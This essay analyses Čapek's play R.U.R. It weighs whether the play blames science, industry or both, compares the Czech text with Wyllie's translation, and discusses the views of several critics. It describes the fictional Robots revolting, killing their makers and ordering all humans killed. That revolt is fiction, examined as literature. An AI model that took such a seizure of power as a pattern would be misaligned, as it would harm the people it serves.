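Čapek and his brother Josef had described a similar scheme long before the play, in their story "Systém". A factory owner tries to rid his human workers of their feelings and wants, and the scheme collapses after one of them discovers that a woman is beautiful. The owner has to keep suppressing feelings and wants that his workers already have, while Young Rossum builds workers without them.

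### Cheap bread

The case for simplifying the human being is stronger than the men selling Robots make it sound. The company has put half a million Robots to work growing wheat in Argentina, and cloth costs a third of what it did. When Busman asks Helena, a president's daughter, what she pays for bread, she has no idea. He enjoys telling her that she doesn't know what it is to find a slice too expensive, and his criticism is fair.

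Besides low prices, Domin predicts that within ten years there will be so much of everything that people can take what they need, and nobody will pay for bread "with his life and hatred". Čapek's audience had reason to take this seriously. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, the forced labour that peasants owed their lords, and as Parker points out, serfdom in Bohemia officially ended only in 1848, within living memory.

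Domin wants human beings to do only what they love, so the Robots' work is supposed to give people time for the joys that young Rossum left out of the Robot, such as playing the violin. If Robots really feel nothing, people gain this time and nobody suffers for it. Sulla is willing to let the staff cut her open, and when Helena asks what would happen to her then, she says only that she would stop moving. On that assumption, Gall is the first person to harm the Robots, by giving them pain nerves.

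Alquist objects that there was something good in service and some virtue in work and tiredness. To Stepney this sounds like privileged people recommending toil they wouldn't want to be forced to do every day. She has a point. Alquist does lay bricks, but he does it to calm his nerves and can come down from the scaffolding whenever he likes.

Stepney's economic objection is stronger. People who have lost their wages can't buy even cheap goods, or Robots to work for them. Domin's plan works only if prices reach zero or somebody shares out the proceeds, and he has no proposal for the years before then. He concedes that terrible things may happen first.

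Even if the plan works, young Rossum's test of what is superfluous still applies to people. Domin calls the appendix and the navel *zbytečnosti* (superfluous things) and uses the related word *zbytečné* (superfluous) for joy and the violin. Ten years later, when the Robots do all the work, Radius tells Helena that people make *zbytečná* words. On the same day, Alquist tells her that births have stopped because women will not have children by men who are *zbyteční*.

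## Does the play blame science, industry or both?

In Act Two, Alquist asks who is to blame, when the answer can no longer help anyone. A hundred thousand Robots have surrounded the directors' house. Fabry has electrified the garden fence, and Busman is drawing up the annual accounts early because he doesn't expect to see the New Year. The men spend much of the act arguing about whose fault it is, and Helena, who has been practising the piano in the next room, later joins them.

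### Tricks and billions

Gall first blames the governments of Europe for teaching the Robots to fight. In the Czech *RUR* he calls it a crime to have made soldiers out of living labour. Alquist says the crime was making Robots at all. Domin regrets nothing, even on "the last day of civilisation", because he thinks the dream of breaking the slavery of work was not a bad one. Alquist interrupts to say that neither Rossum had that dream. He says Old Rossum was thinking of his godless tricks (*bezbožné kejkle*) and Young Rossum was thinking of billions. He adds that the shareholders dream of dividends, and that humanity will die of those dividends.

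Nobody has mentioned before that young Rossum wanted to be rich. When Domin told Helena the story, he praised the man for making workers cheap and left out what he earned by it. Alquist is a hostile witness, since he told Helena that same morning that he prays for God to destroy Domin's works, and he doesn't say how he knows what either Rossum was thinking. But Domin, who has the founders' story by heart, doesn't defend young Rossum now. He shouts "The devil take their dividends!" and says he did it all for himself. His failure to object is probably the best evidence that Alquist is right. (In the 1923 version, which Blackbird (2022) quotes, the young man thinks of "his milliards". Wyllie cuts the sum to millions.)

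Domin wanted to turn all humanity into an aristocracy, with nobody living for a crust of bread or going stupid at somebody else's machine. He seems to mean it. But earlier the same day, believing that the revolt had failed, he told Helena that each country would have its own factory making "national" Robots of different colours and languages. People would train each kind to hate the others so that they could never unite again. He needed another hundred years for the new mankind, whatever it took. He apparently did not notice that mass-producing hatred conflicted with his own hatred of humiliation.

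Alquist then asks who is guilty. Although Hallemeier is in charge of the Robots' psychology and upbringing, he says nobody is, because the Robots have somehow changed and no one can help what they do. Alquist accuses science, technology, Domin, himself and everyone else there. In the Czech he says they have killed mankind for their own megalomania, "for somebody's profits" and for progress. Wyllie's English translation changes the profits to "giving some benefit", so its readers miss that Alquist is blaming business as well as science and technology.

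### Gall's confession

Gall says it was his fault. Three years ago he secretly began changing some of the Robots, mainly their "irritability", a physiologist's word for the capacity to respond to a stimulus. He says he was turning them into people, and that they now know they are stronger than human beings and hate them. He calls it his personal experiment. Helena bursts in and says he is lying to protect her. She had begged him for years to give the Robots a soul, because she thought they couldn't hate people so much if they were a little more like them. Domin answers that nobody can hate more than man hates man.

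Busman asks Gall when he started on these *kejkle*, the word Alquist has just used for old Rossum's tricks. Wyllie translates Busman's word as "playing around" and Alquist's as "rubbish", which loses the repetition. The comparison between Gall and old Rossum is fair. Young Rossum had thrown out the human being to get a worker, and Gall was putting some of the human being back by altering the body to see whether a soul would follow. Old Rossum was doing something close to this with his glands, but Gall did it inside a factory that shipped the results to customers.

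Busman doesn't think Gall's experiment matters, because Gall has altered only a few hundred Robots, which Busman puts at about one in every million. That would mean a few hundred million Robots altogether. At the prologue's rate of fifteen thousand a day, the factory would have made only about fifty-five million in ten years. But Busman soon talks of making a hundred thousand a day, so his figure isn't absurd.

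His conclusion is wrong, though, because it matters a great deal which Robots Gall altered. They include Radius, who leads the attack on the house, and Damon, whom Gall considered his best. A firm in Le Havre bought Damon, the first Robot union was founded there, and by Act Three he heads the Robots' government. Helena has also helped Radius twice in one day, by saving him from the stamping mill and then stopping Fabry from shooting him through the window.

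The ordinary Robots didn't need to hate anyone to kill. In Act One, a newspaper reports that Robot soldiers have massacred more than seven hundred thousand people in the Balkans, and Helena points out that a human commander gave the order. Stepney therefore combines the explanations: the altered Robots learn to hate and give orders, and the rest obey. This fits the plot better than any explanation the characters give. Gall deserves more of the blame according to a University of Kent blog, which says that the humanity he added turned the Robots into an army. But governments had bought Robots as soldiers and trained them, and Gall only gave some of them a reason to change sides.

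The Robots' leaflet also reflects some of young Rossum's thinking. He left out of the Robot whatever didn't serve work, and the Robots are now doing the same to the world. The leaflet tells them to kill all human beings, keep the factories, railways, machines, mines and raw materials, destroy everything else, and go back to work, because work must not stop.

### Busman's avalanche

Busman blames the number of Robots. He says the revolt had to happen once they were stronger than humanity. Their number explains why they win, but by itself it is a poor explanation of the revolt, since even a hundred million Robots like Sulla would keep typing until somebody told them to do something else.

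Busman attributes the number of Robots to demand. When Domin asks whether he thinks the directors are at fault, Busman laughs at the idea that a director controls production. He says the whole world wanted Robots, and he compares the demand to an avalanche that the directors rode while chattering about technology and progress, with every dirty little order adding a stone. He has decided over his accounts that history comes from the small needs of ordinary, slightly thieving people and has nothing to do with great dreams.

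The play partly bears him out. When Helena asks Gall in Act One whether anyone is urging the company to stop, he says that people would lynch whoever did, because Robots make life so much easier. But R.U.R. is the only company that makes Robots, so its customers couldn't have gone elsewhere if it had refused to sell them soldiers. The company also encouraged demand, and one of the posters in Domin's office says that everyone should buy a Robot. Domin himself came up with the idea of making Robots who hate each other, which no customer had asked for.

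Busman tests his theory a few minutes later. He runs out to the Robots with 520 million in cash and cheques, sure that half a billion will buy anything, including his friends' lives. He touches the fence, which Fabry has electrified (with 1,200 volts in the Czech text and 200 in Wyllie's translation), and dies before he gets an answer. The bribe was unlikely to work anyway, because Young Rossum had designed the Robots to need as little as possible.

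None of these explanations accounts for the failure of human births, which would have ended mankind even without a revolt, though more slowly. Alquist blames universal leisure, and Gall says that people are no longer needed and that it is as if making Robots offended nature. Neither man explains how this would stop births, and Stepney can't find an explanation in the play. If there is a cause, though, it is the abundance of cheap Robots, since a single artificial man in old Rossum's laboratory would have put nobody out of work.

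### Biogen and enzyme Omega

The directors have always had a plan in case the Robots revolt. They would sail away on a gunboat with old Rossum's manuscript, which Gall calls their trump card, and wait. Domin says the Robots would be on their knees after a month without new Robots. The directors never told Helena about the plan because they didn't want to worry her, and on the morning of the revolt she burns the manuscript. She is thinking of the children who are no longer being born, and hopes that everything will go back to how it was if the factory closes.

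In Act Two Busman proposes selling the manuscript to the Robots in return for safe passage. Fabry, Gall and Hallemeier vote to sell, though Domin warns that whoever controls production will rule the world. Alquist says "God's will". Domin then goes to the safe and finds the manuscript gone. He can rake only a scrap out of the fireplace, with the words "By adding biogen to".

Gall and Hallemeier know most of the procedure by heart, but not how to make two ingredients, biogen and an enzyme called Omega. The factory needs so little of them that Gall has made them himself, once in a while, and they are so complicated that he has always worked from the manuscript. A Robot cannot live without them. "That was the real secret," Gall says. Domin asks whether Gall could rediscover it. Gall says it might take years of experiments, and even then, "I'm not old Rossum".

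This changes the picture of the two inventors that Domin gave in the prologue. Young Rossum and his successors simplified the body, cut the price and spread Robots across the world, but nobody at the company learned how the essential step in making them worked, and even the head of research was following Old Rossum's recipe. Domin, who once called Old Rossum a lunatic, looks at the ashes and calls them the greatest triumph of the human spirit.

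Stepney doesn't see why the secret should be lost, since the factory is still standing, the Robots ran it, and there must be enough information there to reverse engineer the process. She also thinks Helena burned the only copy, but Helena says she burned both copies, which were apparently close enough together for her to carry them to the same fire.

Gall's lines answer part of Stepney's objection. The Robots worked the vats and the spinning mill, and studying those would show how to make a body but not how to make it live, because that step took place at Gall's bench. This fits Act Three, where the machines keep running but produce only shapeless flesh. But if so little biogen was needed, some should have been left on a shelf, and a good chemist could have tried to analyse it.

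The Robots have no good chemist, because they killed Gall and Hallemeier. They spared Alquist because he works with his hands. "He is a Robot," says Radius in the Czech, which Wyllie translates as "He is a worker." The choice was sensible by young Rossum's standard, but it left no one alive who had made biogen. Alquist knows so little chemistry that he picks his reagents by knocking the bottles together. The Robots then try something like reverse engineering. Damon orders Alquist to experiment on living Robots to find out how they are made, so Alquist has the other Robots hold Damon down and starts cutting. Damon screams and Alquist can't go on, so they learn nothing.

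At the start of that act Alquist is searching through books and cursing science. Wyllie has him say "I wish they'd never written it down," but in the Czech he complains of the opposite, that they didn't write *everything* down. He had accused science of killing mankind, but now he badly needs more of it.

### Good for nothing

Two Robots, Primus and a second Helena, then wander into the laboratory. Gall made them two years earlier, on the same day and from the same material. He meant this Helena to be like the original but thought her a failure, saying that she was beautiful but good for nothing, and would never love anyone or be a mother. She agrees that she is no good for work. She tells Primus that she has found an abandoned house with two dogs, and that when she sits there until sunset with the puppies on her lap, she feels she has done more than she could by working. Primus is reading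 Alquist's formulas and thinks them the greatest thing in the world. She tells him to leave the nasty secret of life alone and come and look at the sunrise.

Alquist hears the Robot Helena laugh and takes her and Primus for human beings. He tests them by saying that he will dissect her, then him, and each offers to die in the other's place. He sends them away as Adam and Eve, empties his test tubes onto the floor, and asks the "great inventors" Rossum, Fabry and Gall what they ever invented to compare with a couple who have invented love. He names only one Rossum and doesn't say which.

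The rest of his speech centres on the phrase *k ničemu*, "good for nothing", which Robot Helena used to describe herself. Alquist says that life will begin again from love, naked and tiny, and that everything people built will be good for nothing to it: cities and factories, art, ideas. He also calls himself God's most *zbytečný*, or "superfluous", servant, using the word Domin had applied to the violin. In Wyllie's version, Alquist says instead that all these works "will not pass away", which makes the speech a tribute to civilisation.

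This verdict is rather unfair to the inventors. Old Rossum discovered the substance the couple are made of, young Rossum founded the factory, and Gall made them with the same alterations that he blames for the massacre. Alquist had told the Robots that life doesn't come out of test tubes, but this Adam and Eve did. Their love is also the nearest thing in the play to a success for old Rossum, since it suggests that his artificial matter can support a real human life after all. Alquist thanks God for it, although old Rossum had wanted to prove God unnecessary.

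It isn't clear that the couple can have children. Young Rossum left out the glands, and nobody says that Gall put them back. Stepney notes that Čapek doesn't explain how falling in love could give them an ability that nobody built into them. She saw a 2012 production whose director, Mark Campbell, dropped the last act, and thinks he may have been right. Without that act, the play ends with the Robots in command and doomed.

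Kinyon has a different worry about the ending, that the next cycle of history may be as violent as the last. In the passage of Genesis that Alquist reads aloud, God tells the first couple to rule over every living thing. The Czech verb, *panujte*, is related to *pán*, "lord" or "master", which is what Radius wanted to be. The verb does echo Radius, but Kinyon goes too far in saying that Alquist proclaims man's return as lord of the universe. That hope is Fabry's, who talks in Act Two of conquering planets and suns. After Alquist puts the Bible down, he speaks in his own words of something small growing in a wasteland. Čapek wasn't sure of the ending either. Kinyon quotes a letter to Olga Scheinpflugová, later his wife, in which he says he was unwell and searched "almost spasmodically" for a resolution in love.

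### Čapek's explanations

In 1923, after a public discussion of the play in London, Čapek complained in the *Saturday Review* that critics had paid too much attention to the Robots, when he had been much more interested in men. The MIT Press Reader quotes his descriptions of the two inventors. Old Rossum is "a typical representative of the scientific materialism" of the nineteenth century, with a "foolish and obstinate" wish to do away with God. Young Rossum is "the modern scientist, untroubled by metaphysical ideas", who sees an experiment as the road to industrial production and is "not concerned to prove, but to manufacture."

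Čapek calls both men scientists here, although in the play the young one is an engineer. If modern science leads to industrial production, it makes little sense to blame only science or only industry. Čapek went on to say that the product of the human brain had escaped the control of human hands, and called this "the comedy of science". He had just explained that Rossum means "Mr. Brain", so his remark about the brain's product more or less applies to what the Rossum firm makes.

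In the same statement, Čapek also described a "comedy of truth", in which opposed characters are all right. Domin is right that technology frees people from hard labour, and Alquist is right that it demoralises them. Busman is right that only industry can meet modern needs, Helena is right to be afraid of it, and even the Robots seem to be right. So no single speech in Act Two can be Čapek's verdict, including Alquist's, which critics often treat that way. Čapek does not include either Rossum among the characters he calls right.

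By 1935 Čapek was easier on science. In a newspaper column that year, translated into English in 1996 as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, he says he was thinking of science, not technology, when he created the Robots. The translator, Cyril Simsa, notes that Čapek distinguishes the two words throughout. Čapek admires the "patient ingenious scholarly tinkering" of chemists and says he meant the play as a protest against "the mechanical superstition of our times". Much like old Rossum, he describes his invention as a material in which life could have developed if it hadn't taken another path. But he was writing to complain about metal robots in films, which gave him a reason to side with the chemists, and he still thought it would be bad taste to create life in a test tube. He admits that his Robots get their souls only with "considerable inaccuracy and mysticism", which is probably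 the best available answer to Stepney's question about children.

### Saviours and masters

In *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, the Czech novelist Ivan Klíma blames neither science nor industry. He thinks Čapek most feared "uncontrolled Faustian desire", the delusion of a man who feels equal to the creator and tries to make the world fit his own idea. Domin is such a man, a revolutionary with a grand plan, and Alquist, who would rather lay one brick, is the alternative. Klíma, who had seen half a century of violent upheavals in his own country, says they support Čapek's side of the argument.

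Klíma's reading of the play as a story about idealists fits Domin well, and old Rossum fairly well, since he did want to replace the creator. But young Rossum had no wish to save anybody, and neither did Busman's customers. Klíma quotes Domin's defence of his dream and answers it with the line about the brick, from Act One, rather than with Alquist's actual reply. That reply is about tricks, billions and dividends, and is harder to fit into this reading.

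Kinyon also sees a revolutionary in the play, but she identifies him as Radius. She compares him with the Communist leaders whom Čapek criticised in a 1924 essay for offering power instead of help. In her reading, which draws on Hegel's account of masters and slaves, Radius wants human beings to recognise him as their master, and defeats himself by killing them. Damon tells Alquist that the Robots learned from people. Anyone who wants to be like people has to kill and rule, he says, as their history books show. His charge is against humanity in general and doesn't depend on what either Rossum did.

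A third way to read the play is as a biblical story of creation, fall and salvation. Nána sees the end of births as a second expulsion from paradise, and Alquist finishes with Simeon's words in Luke's Gospel on seeing the infant Jesus. On this reading the original sin should be old Rossum's, since he set out to compete with God. But the disaster came only after his nephew, who had no quarrel with God, found a way to make money from the discovery.
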